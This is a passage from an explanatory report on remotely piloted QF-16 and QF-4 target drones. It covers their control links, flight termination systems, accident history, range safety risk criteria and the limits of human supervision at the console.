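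The first QF-16 flight by the squadron's detachment at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, on 10 February 2017, also had a pilot aboard. The detachment's commander called piloted flying critical to developing the remote and empty missions (Kenney, 2017).

When a safety pilot is aboard for a rehearsal, the remote pilot cannot control the brakes or the nosewheel steering. This restriction is meant to reduce risk, but it also means the remote crew cannot practise that part of the takeoff and landing.

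The engine may also differ between the rehearsal and the mission. Before a flight with no pilot on board, mechanics replace the jet's engine with an older model, because the newer one is worth keeping. The Air Force does not allow the older engines on piloted QF-16 flights, so the rehearsal can confirm the flight profile and control settings, but the replacement engine has to be tested in ground checks and during the takeoff run.

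### Which control system is in use

Accounts of the computer system behind the controllers' consoles use two names, the older of which is the Gulf Range Drone Control System (GRDCS). Engineers at Eglin developed it in the early 1980s to support tests of the AIM-120 missile. They borrowed from a system at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico that could fly drones in formation.

The Air Force still used the name GRDCS in its February 2019 budget request, which included money for software updates. In the request for 2024, the name Advanced Airborne Threat Target Control System (AATTCS) replaces it in an almost identical description, according to a summary by HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Target Control System (TCS) Sustainment and Support* (2023) lists Eglin as the place where engineers develop AATTCS software and does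 not mention GRDCS. Alvarez reports that the control stations at Tyndall use AATTCS.

AATTCS is therefore the official name of the system in use now. Mudge still said GRDCS in an interview published after July 2022, perhaps out of habit or because the name changed later. The Air Force does not explain in these documents whether it built a new system or renamed an upgraded one. The matching budget language and the continued work at Eglin suggest that much of the system stayed the same. Wise's and Brown's descriptions of the modes are probably still broadly accurate, though the displays and the limits on numbers may have changed.

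The 2023 notice describes a replacement for the 1980s ground data link and names the targets' onboard radio as the "Multi-Service Data Link – Encrypted" transponder. This is better evidence of protection against false commands than Boeing's early briefings offered. But the Air Force does not seem to consider the work finished. Its 2026 request, as summarised by HigherGov, lists encryption among the improvements needed to close gaps in the control system, along with longer range, new frequencies and the ability to command more targets at once.

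### How far the link reaches

The control station talks to the jet through antennas along the Gulf Coast. Because the signal travels by line of sight, the height of the antenna and the height of the jet both affect how far away the crew can control it. A common approximation is:

distance to the radio horizon in nautical miles = 1.23 × (√antenna height in feet + √aircraft height in feet)

For an antenna 100 feet above the sea, the maximum line-of-sight radio distance to a jet at 20,000 feet is 1.23 × (10 + 141.4), or about 186 nautical miles. The numbers in parentheses are the square roots of the two heights in feet. For a jet at 500 feet, the distance is 1.23 × (10 + 22.4), or about 40 nautical miles.

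A controller who flies a target low to imitate an attacker could lose contact with it at a third of the link's 120-mile range.

A relay aircraft extends the controllers' reach by passing commands and flight data between the target jet and the shore. From 20,000 feet, its radio horizon to a jet at 500 feet is about 201 nautical miles. The Air Force's 2023 notice includes relay aircraft among those that the control system tracks. However, using a relay adds another aircraft and another set of radios that have to keep working.

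### Why delay matters

Distance adds almost no delay on a direct link, because a radio signal covers 120 nautical miles in less than a thousandth of a second. Most of the delay comes from the equipment that measures, packages, transmits and processes the data. A human controller then needs time to see a change and react.

The effect of a delay depends on how quickly the thing being controlled moves. Engineers express it as a phase lag, which is the fraction of a cycle by which a correction arrives late:

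phase lag in radians = frequency in radians per second × delay in seconds

Suppose, for illustration, that the jet's nose is bobbing up and down about once every 2.1 seconds (3 radians per second) and each correction arrives 0.3 seconds late. The correction then lags the motion by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees of a full cycle. A correction meant to push the nose down at the top of its swing arrives when the nose is already on its way down.

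Engineers often design a control loop to tolerate about 45 degrees of additional phase lag before its corrections start to feed an oscillation. The delay in this example would use up that entire margin, and the bobbing could grow with each correction. The F-16 is especially sensitive to delay because its designers made it slightly unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds so that it would turn faster, and its onboard computer has to keep correcting it.

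Following a path requires much slower corrections. If the jet weaves about its intended track at 0.3 radians per second, or one cycle about every 21 seconds, the same delay produces a phase lag of only about 5 degrees. A controller or a computer on the ground can manage that easily.

This is why the aircraft has to run the fast stabilisation itself. A ground controller can usefully decide on a turn, a height or the end of a mission, but requiring them to approve each movement of the tail would make the jet less safe.

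Delay also affects the Air Force's plans for controlling targets by satellite. In *Target Control System (TCS) Satellite Communications (SATCOM) Command & Control (C2) Capabilities* (2024), the U.S. Air Force asked companies about large groups of short-delay satellites in low Earth orbit. It wanted to control targets at different ranges without building and maintaining as many ground antennas.

The delay in controlling a jet by satellite depends heavily on the satellite's orbit. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres up, so a command relayed through it takes roughly 0.24 seconds to reach the jet, and the crew waits about as long again to see the response. A signal relayed through a satellite 550 kilometres overhead takes about 0.004 seconds to travel up and back down.

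## What happens when the link or the controls fail

A ground controller can fly a jet only while the radio link works and the aircraft responds. If either fails, the QF-16 can use recovery routines stored on board, and its controller can follow an emergency checklist. The last resort is to destroy the aircraft. Most of the evidence on how well such measures work comes from the older QF-4, because the Air Force lost several with nobody aboard and published the causes of some of the crashes.

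### Routines stored on the aircraft

Boeing has not published the steps of the QF-16's all-attitude recovery, takeoff abort or lost-link manoeuvre, but the purpose of each one gives some idea of how it has to work.

The all-attitude recovery has to work at any attitude (the angle of the jet's nose and wings to the horizon), even upside down. Pilots learn to roll the wings level before raising the nose, because pulling back on the stick while inverted makes a dive steeper. A computer can do this faster than a controller, who first has to work out from a screen which way up the jet is. In a 45-degree dive at 500 knots, a jet loses about 600 feet every second, so a dive from 10,000 feet lasts about 17 seconds. The recovery depends on working controls and a correct measurement of the jet's attitude.

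The takeoff abort helps only while the jet is on the runway with room left to stop. At 150 knots, the jet covers about 250 feet a second, so a controller who takes two seconds to react uses up about 500 feet of runway.

Boeing has not said whether a jet that loses the link climbs, circles or heads for a set point. Climbing could restore the link if the jet has dropped below the radio horizon, but not if its receiver is broken. Any of these manoeuvres would mainly give people on the ground time to change transmitters or bring in a relay aircraft. If they can't restore the link, the jet will run out of fuel and come down.

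While the link still works, the controller can follow an emergency checklist, a series of steps prepared for a particular fault. A pilot using one typically switches off a suspect function or changes to a backup. This helps only if the jet can fly without the broken part.

### Destroying the aircraft

If none of this works, controllers can destroy the drone with its flight termination system. Official accounts give two different grounds for doing so. The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned drone crashes at Tyndall* (2013) says controllers destroy a drone that leaves its approved flight plan, while Ponder's *Drone crashes on take-off from Holloman* (2006) gives the reason as loss of control. The two grounds differ because a jet can stray from its plan while its controls still work.

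It is less clear who gives the order to destroy the aircraft. The controller destroyed a QF-4 in 2004, but Mudge describes safety staff destroying the QF-16 that stopped responding after an F-35's missile hit it. The rules may have changed or may differ between ranges.

The Air Force has not made public what triggers automatic termination. If the trigger is a lost signal, firing the charge too soon could destroy a healthy jet over a brief interruption, while waiting too long could mean the jet is already over people. At 500 knots, a jet 60 nautical miles offshore can reach the coast in about seven minutes.

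Insinna's diagram shows the ground equipment that commands termination as separate from the drone control system. A separate radio path would let people destroy a jet even if its ordinary command receiver had failed. However, *Air Force Aerial Targets* (Reedy, 2011) lists destroying targets among the control system's functions, so the two systems may share some equipment. According to Wise, the QF-16's termination system complies with RCC 319, a common standard for US test ranges.

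On 19 August 2010, the 780th Test Squadron tested the explosive charge at Eglin Air Force Base by blowing up a retired F-16 on the ground (King, 2010, *F-16 destruction is step toward fighter's new role*). The squadron wanted to show that the charge would end a flight immediately and to measure the debris footprint, the area where the pieces land. The charge split the jet in two between the cockpit and the wings. Insinna reported that the results confirmed the charge would end a QF-16's flight.

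The Air Force ran this test only once. Cejas told Colucci that it was expensive and that engineers did much of the analysis beforehand, including predicting how likely the charge was to destroy the jet.

Because the F-16 was standing still, the test could not show directly where debris from a moving jet would land. Without air resistance, a piece that breaks off at 20,000 feet and 500 knots would travel about five nautical miles before hitting the ground. Drag shortens that distance by an amount that depends on the piece's shape and weight. Range safety staff therefore have to combine the ground test with calculations of how debris falls, which they also use to estimate casualties.

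The charge is also a hazard after a crash. Its short-life battery runs down within 24 hours. After a QF-4 crashed at Holloman in 2006, clean-up crews had to wait 24 hours before starting work.

### The runaway Hellcat of 1956

On 16 August 1956 the Navy launched a radio-controlled F6F-5K Hellcat from Point Mugu, on the coast northwest of Los Angeles, as a target for a missile test. It climbed out over the Pacific but did not respond to its controllers' commands. It then turned left and headed for Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'* gives two possible causes, a failure of the transmitter on the ground or of the receiver in the aircraft.

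The controllers knew they had lost control of the Hellcat but could do nothing about it. The Navy asked the Air Force to shoot it down, which suggests that the Navy could not destroy the aircraft by radio.

According to the aviation historian Peter Merlin in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, two F-89D Scorpion interceptors caught up with the Hellcat at 30,000 feet, northeast of Los Angeles. Each had a pilot, a radar observer and 104 unguided rockets. The crews waited for the drone to reach a thinly populated area, but a design fault in the automatic fire-control system stopped them from firing while turning, and the Hellcat kept circling.

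The crews switched to manual firing. The interceptors had come with gunsights, but the Air Force had removed them because the automatic system was supposed to do the aiming. Each crew fired three salvos, and all 208 rockets missed.

The rockets did far more damage than the Hellcat. The three largest fires burned about 600 acres, and one came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. Fragments went through two homes in Palmdale and hit a car carrying two people. No one was injured. The Hellcat eventually ran out of fuel, cut through power lines and crashed in the desert about eight miles east of Palmdale's airport. Neither Merlin nor the newspaper gives a total cost.

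A termination charge might have ended the flight over the Pacific, but if the drone's receiver had failed, the charge would have needed its own receiver or an automatic trigger. More generally, people can serve as a backup only if they have the equipment to take over. The Air Force had put two people in each interceptor but had removed the gunsights they needed when the automation failed.

### Failures over open ranges

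By the time of the QF-4, controllers could destroy a drone they could no longer control. On 8 September 2004, an unmanned QF-4E exceeded its flight limits over White Sands Missile Range and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases QF-4 accident report*, the controller and the autopilot both tried and failed to correct the problem. The controller then sent a destruct command by ultra-high-frequency radio, and the jet hit the ground in two pieces. No one was injured, and the Air Force put the damage at $1.5 million.

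Air Combat Command blamed the jet's failure to react properly to the controller's inputs. It did not explain why the jet had exceeded its limits in the first place, so the controller, the autopilot or something else could have caused the original problem.

Controllers destroyed another QF-4E over the Gulf on 25 April 2006. The only available account is a user-edited entry in a crash database, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas QF-4E Phantom II 71-1083, Tuesday 25 April 2006* (2009). About three minutes after an F-15's missile missed the drone completely, the drone pitched up violently without a command from the controller. Investigators traced the fault to the electro-hydraulic equipment that moved the horizontal tail, which had gone to its full nose-up position. The jet lost speed and entered a flat spin, dropping as it turned. Controllers destroyed it as it fell past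 2,000 feet, about 88 miles south of Tyndall.

The controller could see that the jet was out of control and keep it from going anywhere else, but could not save it because a radio command could not repair the tail mechanism.

On 10 July 2013, operators at Tyndall destroyed a QF-4 over the Gulf as it returned from a routine mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-4 Doesn't Make It Home* gives the official reason as "safety considerations". GCAC News' *Tyndall target drone crashes* (2013), a digest of local newspaper stories, adds that the jet had veered from its planned path near the coastal town of Port St. Joe. If so, the operators used the system as intended, destroying a stray jet while it was still over water. Neither outlet gives a cause, so it is unclear whether the operators could have brought the jet home.

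### Failures close to the ground

A week later, on 17 July 2013, another QF-4 crashed eight seconds after taking off from Tyndall. The cause was a faulty attitude and heading reference system, which measures the aircraft's orientation and how fast it is changing. According to UAS Vision, which reproduced the Air Force's announcement, investigators found a defect in the part that handled pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls.

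An autopilot keeps the nose steady using the pitch rate, which is how fast the nose is rising or falling. The C term in the Calspan patent's control formula does this. If the measured rate is wrong, the autopilot can push the nose further in the direction it is already moving. The QF-4 pitched up and down rapidly, then dropped its nose 33 degrees and hit the runway.

The controller followed the correct emergency checklist, but it made no difference. QF-4 crews could watch a takeoff from their van beside the runway, so the controller may well have seen the nose moving up and down. But the controller's commands probably had to pass through the same autopilot that was receiving the false data, and eight seconds was very little time to recognise the fault and work through the checklist.

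The termination charge would not have helped so close to the base. After the crash, nobody knew what state the charge was in, and a fire was burning nearby. Everstine (2014), in *Autopilot problems caused July QRF-4C drone crash*, reports that Highway 98 stayed closed for about 24 hours. Nobody was injured. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the loss at nearly $4.6 million, including damage to the runway and a barrier.

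Something very similar happened on 7 February 2014, when a QF-4E was on final approach to Holloman. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Attitude Gyro Failure Caused QF-4E Crash*, a gyro, a spinning sensor that measures the jet's orientation, failed and sent false data to the automatic flight control computer. The jet again pitched up and down rapidly. The controller again followed the correct checklist, but the pitching continued until the jet hit the ground. The Air Force put the loss at $4.9 million.

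This jet crashed about five miles from the base, in a part of White Sands National Monument that is normally open to visitors. Staff had closed the area beforehand, as they do whenever the Air Force runs tests overhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-4 Crashes near Holloman*. The damage on the ground included two federal road signs.

Two older takeoff crashes are less well documented. Ponder describes a QF-4E that went out of control a few feet above the runway at Holloman on 10 August 2006, but gives no cause. Another climbed steeply after taking off from Tyndall on 25 October 2001 and crashed in woods near the base, according to a user-edited entry from the Aviation Safety Network (2014).

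At least seven unmanned QF-4s were lost in accidents between 2001 and early 2014, four of them during takeoff or landing. The U.S. Air Force's *Last 'new' Phantom returns to service* reports that QF-4s had flown more than 600 unmanned missions by the time the last conversion was delivered. These figures suggest that roughly one unmanned flight in a hundred ended in an accidental loss. The true rate may be higher, because some losses may not have become public.

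### Which failures a person could contain

The table lists the losses described in enough detail to judge what people could do. The last column is inferred from the reported causes.

| Loss | What the controller could do | What ended the flight | What might have saved the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellcat, August 1956 | Nothing, because commands had no effect | An empty fuel tank | A backup transmitter or receiver |
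| QF-4E, September 2004 | Try to correct the stall, then destroy the jet | The controller's destruct command | Automatic limits that prevented the stall |
| QF-4E, April 2006 | Destroy the jet | A destruct command | A backup for the tail mechanism |
| QF-4, 10 July 2013 | Destroy the jet | A destruct command | Unknown |
| QF-4, 17 July 2013 | Follow the checklist, without effect | Impact on the runway | A second attitude sensor and automatic comparison |
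| QF-4E, February 2014 | Follow the checklist, without effect | Impact in a closed area | A second attitude sensor and automatic comparison |

In the three failures over open ranges, people protected those below by destroying the jet. They could choose to do this because the jet was high enough and the area beneath it was empty enough. Controllers did not save the aircraft in any of the six cases, but this is partly because the cases come from accident reports. When a controller notices a fault and lands the jet safely, there is no crash to investigate.

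Safety pilots probably also prevented some crashes. According to Reedy, QF-4s flew 1,102 missions in fiscal 2011, only 15 of them with nobody aboard. On the other flights, a pilot who felt the nose start to bob could switch off the automatic controls and fly by looking at the horizon. A ground controller could not do this in July 2013 or February 2014.

Only automation could plausibly have saved the two jets with bad attitude data. It would have had to detect the fault within seconds, for example by comparing several sensors and rejecting the one that disagreed. Other kinds of automation would not necessarily have helped. All-attitude recovery and automatic ground avoidance both need to know the jet's attitude, so with false data either could steer the jet into a crash.

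In 1956, neither people nor automation contained the Hellcat. The obvious remedy for a jet that nobody can command is to have a system destroy it automatically. A person then no longer makes that decision, but the Hellcat's controllers were already unable to intervene.

For the crashes near the ground, people made the most useful decisions before the flight. The monument's staff had kept visitors away from the place where the jet came down in 2014, and the Air Force used a separate runway for drones at Tyndall. These measures protected people without anyone having to diagnose a fault in the air.

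### The QF-16's accident record

No accident report on the loss of an unmanned QF-16 appears to be public. Air Combat Command's *F-16C Accident Report Released* (2015) covers a crash with a pilot on board, not a failure of remote control, though it is easy to confuse the two because the pilot's squadron also flies QF-16s. Matthew LaCourse, a civilian employee of the 82nd Aerial Targets Squadron, died in November 2014 while flying an F-16C over the Gulf, after he lost sight of the lead aircraft in the formation and became disoriented.

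Accidents may have happened without a public report. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* puts the destruction of a military aircraft in Class A, the most serious category, which leads to a safety investigation. The Air Force normally keeps the safety board's findings confidential, but it publishes the results of a separate accident investigation when it holds one.

The QF-16 would probably cope better than the QF-4 with a bad sensor. The F-16's original flight control computer has its own redundant motion sensors and keeps stabilising the jet even if the added autopilot receives false data. The autopilot could still send a wrong stick command, but the original computer would limit how violently the jet responded. Wise also proposed using satellite navigation to estimate errors in the gyros, which could catch a slowly drifting sensor.

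Wise promised in a briefing that the equipment added to the QF-16 would be more than twice as reliable as the QF-4's. In testing, it failed more often than the Air Force allowed, and DOT&E did not compare its reliability with that of the QF-4's equipment.

The QF-16 has made too few flights without a pilot for a record free of accidental losses to be strong evidence that it is safer than the QF-4. If each of the roughly 20 jets set aside for live firing every year makes one such flight, that is about 200 flights in ten years. At the QF-4's rate of roughly one accidental loss per hundred flights, the Air Force would expect about two losses in that time, but would still have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none.

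## Why ground operators are kept, and how well they can supervise

Removing the pilot from a fighter protects the pilot, but if the jet fails, nobody on board can steer it away from people on boats, in houses near the range or in other aircraft. Air forces keep ground controllers and range safety staff largely to protect these people. The Range Commanders Council, through which US test ranges agree on common rules, requires in its *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) that a test flight without a pilot on board pose no more risk than one with a pilot.

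### Calculating the risk to people below

Range safety staff express the danger of a flight as expected casualties, meaning the average number of people it would kill or seriously injure if the range could repeat it many times. In its simplest form:

expected casualties = probability of a crash × lethal area × population density

The lethal area is the ground where a crash would kill or seriously injure anyone present. Its size depends on how big the aircraft is and how hard it hits.

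Suppose an unmanned fighter has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing on each flight, roughly the QF-4's record, and a crash endangers a 100-metre square (0.01 square kilometres) of countryside with 50 people per square kilometre. The expected casualties per flight are 0.01 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.005, or one casualty every 200 flights on average.

If the jet also has a flight termination system that fails once in 100 uses and otherwise drops the jet on empty ground, only one crash in 100 still threatens anyone. Expected casualties then fall to 0.00005 per flight, or one in every 20,000 flights.

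Flying over the sea reduces expected casualties even more. With one five-person boat in every 100 square kilometres, the population density is 0.05 people per square kilometre, a thousandth of the figure on land. Expected casualties are then 0.000005 without a termination system and 0.00000005 with one.

These figures are optimistic in two respects. The termination system does not protect people if debris from the destroyed jet falls on their village. The calculation also assumes that whatever makes the jet fail leaves the termination system intact, but a missile hit could damage both.

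### What the ranges allow

*Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), the Range Commanders Council's standard 321, sets the main limits. It allows a single mission at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public as a whole and 0.0003 among people essential to the mission, who have accepted some danger as part of their work.

There is also an individual limit: no member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty on one mission. Without this rule, a range could meet the collective limit while concentrating the danger on very few people. For example, a lone fisherman with a 50 in a million chance of serious injury would face 50 times the individual limit, but would add only 0.00005 to the expected casualties, half the collective limit.

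Standard 321 was written for rockets, missiles and artillery, and excludes unmanned aircraft. The separate 2018 criteria for unmanned aircraft are much stricter, requiring less than one expected casualty per million flight hours unless the range can keep the aircraft over unpopulated ground. But the Range Commanders Council did not intend those criteria for expendable targets, and notes that targets in live-fire tests may need the kind of analysis in standard 321. Neither fully fits a QF-16, so it makes sense to compare the illustrative flights with both.

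| Illustrative flight | Expected casualties | Compared with the limit of 0.0001 per mission | Compared with one per million hours, for a 1.2-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over countryside, no termination system | 0.005 | 50 times the limit | About 4,000 times the limit |
| Over countryside, with termination system | 0.00005 | Half the limit | About 40 times the limit |
| Over sea, no termination system | 0.000005 | One-twentieth of the limit | About 4 times the limit |
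| Over sea, with termination system | 0.00000005 | Far below | About one-twentieth of the limit |

Only the flight over the sea with a termination system meets both. Flying over the sea protects people more than the explosive charge does. This fits the priorities of the Range Commanders Council, which wants ranges to contain the hazard inside an empty area wherever they can and to rely on a casualty calculation only when they cannot.

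A risk estimate just under a limit is not very reassuring. For rocket launches, the Council acknowledges that the plausible values around a calculated risk can span several orders of magnitude. It lets a test range ignore this uncertainty only if the estimate is below a third of the collective limit. The estimate for the countryside flight with a termination system is half the limit, so its planners would have to work out how wrong that estimate might be.

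Ranges meet the risk limits for aircraft and ships by keeping them out of areas where the risk is too high. They must keep uninvolved aircraft out of any airspace where the chance of a hit by dangerous debris exceeds one in a million. For aircraft essential to the mission, the threshold is one in 100,000, so the chase pilot and the crew of the radar aircraft may be exposed to about ten times the risk allowed for an airliner's passengers.

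These limits are advisory. A range commander can accept a higher risk when the mission seems important enough, but must understand the extra danger and document the decision, preferably before the flight.

### How reliable a termination system has to be

The illustrative system failed once in 100 uses. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the current edition of standard 319, requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence, which means an average of at most one failure in 1,000 uses.

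Testers could not demonstrate a reliability of 0.999 by blowing up aircraft, because they would need about 3,000 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. The Air Force destroyed one F-16 on the ground as a test. The Council instead treats the requirement as met if the designers follow its detailed rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight. This is a sensible substitute, but it makes 0.999 more an engineering standard than a measured reliability.

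The standard specifically requires fighters converted into targets to have at least one termination path that is independent of the ordinary command link. If an aircraft has only one, the command link must also be able to end the flight as a backup. The independent path takes priority, and the backup must not be able to override it or cause it to fail.

These rules also help explain why official accounts differ over who destroys a drone. The safety staff destroyed the QF-16 that an F-35 had hit, but Mudge told The War Zone that a controller can also destroy a drone from the console. These two methods match the primary and backup paths in standard 319, under which the range's safety staff are in charge of termination unless the range agrees otherwise.

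A range may also fit an automatic trigger that fires when the radio signal disappears. The Range Commanders Council lets designers set it to fire only when both the command link and the termination link are lost. This prevents a brief fault in one radio from destroying a healthy jet, but the trigger won't fire if a faulty receiver registers noise as a valid signal.

Wise called the QF-16's system compliant in 2011, when an earlier edition was in force. Systems that a range has already approved do not normally have to meet later editions.

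### What a person adds

A computer can fly the jet along a path and a radio signal can set off the charge, so people are useful mainly because flights go wrong in ways designers did not foresee.

A person may notice that a sensor is wrong by checking it against a second source of information. For example, people compare cockpit and console readings before takeoff, and the chase pilot checks that the jet is rolling straight. Once the jet is airborne and out of sight, a controller who has only the jet's instrument readings may be as badly misled as the autopilot.

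A person can also judge whether a damaged jet is still flyable, as Mudge did after the F-35's missile hit. Deciding what to do is harder when the jet only partly works. Bringing it home means flying a damaged aircraft towards a runway with a road at the end, while destroying it offshore loses an aircraft that might have landed. The Council's 2018 criteria call for range rules on what to do with damaged aircraft, such as using a different route home, but somebody still has to decide whether the jet is damaged enough for those rules to apply.

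Deciding to destroy a jet creates its own risk, which the Range Commanders Council calls conditional risk. The Council tells ranges to check beforehand that their termination rules would not endanger people. If a jet is briefly over an island, waiting ten seconds might be safer than destroying it immediately. A safety officer with a good map can make that choice, and so could well-designed software if its map included boats in the area.

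Another reason to have people involved is to deal with boats and other aircraft, which often means talking to people outside the test. The crew of the radar aircraft can find a fishing boat, ask someone to call it, and move the firing track if the boat stays put. Ranges must also prepare for an unauthorized aircraft entering closed airspace, for losing contact with air traffic control, and for times when neither the jet's controllers nor air traffic control knows where the jet is.

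Finally, someone has to be responsible for the decision to end a flight or let it continue. A Defense Department instruction makes each range commander responsible for the safety of missions on the range. The safety staff act on the commander's behalf, and the commander cannot transfer the responsibility to the organisation whose aircraft is flying. Legal responsibility therefore rests mainly with the range rather than with the person flying the aircraft. This responsibility gives people a reason to prepare carefully and to stop a doubtful flight, but it does not help them notice a fault sooner.

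### Watching for rare faults

These functions depend on people staying alert, and people are poor at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In an experiment from the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer jump around a dial for two hours and report each double jump. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 25 per cent after that.

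A person "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself. As the automation becomes more reliable, faults become rarer, and the supervisor gets less practice at catching them.

This loss of attention probably matters less for a QF-16 than for a surveillance drone that circles all day. A typical target mission lasts a little over an hour, the crew is busy for much of it, and the co-pilot's main job is to watch. The controllers also know when to expect trouble, because a missile is on its way. The quiet legs to and from the range are more like watching Mackworth's dial. The Air Force does not seem to have published any measurements of how often its target controllers miss a fault, so it is hard to tell how much attention they lose.

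### Stress at the console

Remote flying can also overload a pilot. *Crash Course* (Merlin, 2013), a NASA history of accidents involving unmanned aircraft, describes an October 1973 test of a three-eighths-scale model of the F-15. A B-52 released the unpowered model at about 45,000 feet, and the research pilot Einar Enevoldson flew it from a cockpit on the ground for nine minutes. Researchers expected his heart rate to be 70 to 80 beats per minute, which was typical of a piloted test flight, but it reached 130 to 140.

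Enevoldson missed the physical sensations of flight and found that his workload rose. Time also seemed to speed up. When he repeated the mission in a simulator, he had to run it at 1.5 times normal speed before the pace felt the same. Bill Dana, who flew the model two months later, said he was calm until the launch and then keyed up until the recovery. In a real research aircraft, he worried beforehand and settled down once he was flying.

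The episode suggests that a pilot sitting safely on the ground is not necessarily calmer, and that a person who feels rushed may have less attention to spare for an unexpected fault. But this evidence comes from two test pilots flying a new vehicle, and a fast heartbeat does not mean bad flying. Enevoldson's flight was flawless. He had a television view from the model's nose, which the QF-16's controllers do not have.

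### How long a takeover takes

To take over from the computer, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the aircraft is doing, choose a response and send it. The aircraft then has to react.

The equipment accounts for very little of the delay in terminating a flight. According to the Range Commanders Council, most ranges accept up to a quarter of a second between the termination command and its effect. A jet at 500 knots travels about 210 feet in that time. If the people involved take 20 seconds to act, it travels nearly three nautical miles.

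Responding to a jet that has stopped obeying commands could easily take twenty seconds. Suppose the controller spends ten seconds making sure that the jet is not responding, five trying to recover it and three telling the safety officer, who then takes two to press the button. The jet would keep flying during that time, and debris from 20,000 feet could then travel up to five miles further if air resistance did not slow it. The safety officer would therefore have to treat a jet heading for the shore as an emergency when it was still almost eight miles out.

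This is why the Council tells ranges to include the safety officer's reaction time, along with delays in tracking and displays, when they calculate how close an aircraft may come to a protected area. A slow but predictable human response can be safe if the range leaves enough empty space around the flight, but keeping a person in the decision then leaves a smaller area for the test.

No amount of planning creates time near the ground. The QF-4 that crashed in July 2013 was in the air for eight seconds.

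### Trusting the automation too much or too little

In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), Hobbs and Li, both then at the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarise research on how people decide whether to rely on a machine. People usually assume at first that automation is perfect, so they trust it too much, but a single visible mistake can destroy that trust. In one study of a system that automatically steers fighters away from the ground, a pilot told researchers that one error would probably make pilots switch it off.

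Workload also affects trust, because an operator with too much to do may rely more on the automation. A target controller is likely to be busiest, and so most tempted to rely on the automation, just after a missile strike, when the automation is also most likely to be working with damaged controls or false data.

A controller who trusts the computer too much might wait for an automatic recovery that won't happen, while one who trusts it too little might take over a jet that the computer was handling well, and perhaps make a bad correction from a screen. Hobbs and Li call the aim calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a machine only where it is reliable.

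The paper is a review, not an experiment, and much of the research it covers concerns other kinds of automation. It establishes that these errors are common enough to plan for, but not how often they occur at a drone console.

The two researchers also describe which tasks suit each kind of supervision. Having a person approve each action (human in the loop) works best for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a route. When actions come too fast for a person to approve, it suits the task better to have someone watch and intervene (human on the loop). The QF-16 fits this advice, because controllers choose the manoeuvres and the aircraft stabilises itself.

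### How many jets one person can supervise

Researchers who study the control of several robots at once use a simple estimate:

number of aircraft = 1 + (time each can be left alone ÷ time each needs when attended to)

If each jet needs 15 seconds of attention and can then fly unattended for 45, one controller can handle 1 + 45 ÷ 15 = 4 jets, because the other three can fly unattended while the controller deals with one. One pilot can reportedly control four QF-16s too, but the timings in this example are invented.

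The estimate, like the reported limit of four, holds only while every jet is working normally. If each jet has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure on a flight, and failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of four will fail is about 1 in 25, but the chance that two or more will fail is only about 1 in 1,700.

Failures on several jets may well be related, because one faulty ground transmitter or one mistake in the control software could affect all four at once. A range that flies several targets may therefore need to keep a second controller ready or make sure that each jet can hold a safe path without help.

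### When people cause the accident

Supervisors can also make things worse, as can the many other people who prepare an aircraft for flight. Merlin argues that most mishaps come from a series of events rather than one mistake, and lists training, mission planning, control station design, and budget and schedule pressure among the recurring factors.

On the F-15 model's ninth flight, on 10 July 1974, a helicopter was supposed to catch the model's parachute in mid-air, and the large main parachute should then have come off. Instead, it stayed attached and dragged on the helicopter, pulling out more and more line. The crew braked the winch to try to force it off, and the line broke. They never used the emergency cutter. The model came down on the desert under its parachute, and the wind dragged it nearly a quarter of a mile.

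Investigators traced the failure to the crew chief, who had assembled the release mechanism incorrectly, and to an inspector who missed the error. The manufacturer's design allowed the parts to go together the wrong way, and the instructions were scattered across several documents.

Enevoldson had done his job from the ground cockpit and could not have corrected any of this. The helicopter crew had an emergency line cutter but did not use it. Merlin does not say why, and cutting the line sooner might not have changed much. Still, the incident is a reason not to count a cutter or a destruct button as protection just because somebody can reach it.

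Pressing a kill switch may not work either. In July 2019, the remote pilot of a 95-kilogram demonstration drone lost control of it at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The kill switch had no effect, according to *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2023), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into controlled airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt.

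The person supervising that flight recognised the problem and responded, but the switch failed. The drone was much simpler than a QF-16, so this failure is not evidence of how reliable the Air Force's termination systems are. It does show why standard 319 requires so much testing of a component that crews hope never to use.

Accident histories leave out the flights on which people caught a fault. These two still show that counting only pilot errors would miss much of the human contribution to accidents, which often comes from a workshop or a design office.

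### How far training and better displays help

Defenders of human supervision can reply that most of these weaknesses have remedies, and Dana's flight offers some support. At Enevoldson's suggestion, he had trained in a simulator running at 1.4 times normal speed, which he later said made it more realistic. He still found the model somewhat harder to control than the simulator. Such practice could prepare controllers for feeling rushed, but one pilot's impression cannot show that it prevents accidents.

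Experience with a system's faults also helps people judge when to trust it. Hobbs and Li cite a 2005 chess tournament for teams of humans and computers. The winning team had practised with its programs enough to know their weaknesses, and it won without a grandmaster or the strongest program. A target controller whose jet is falling has less time to think than a chess player, but simulated failures can give controllers a similar familiarity with the system's faults before the flight.

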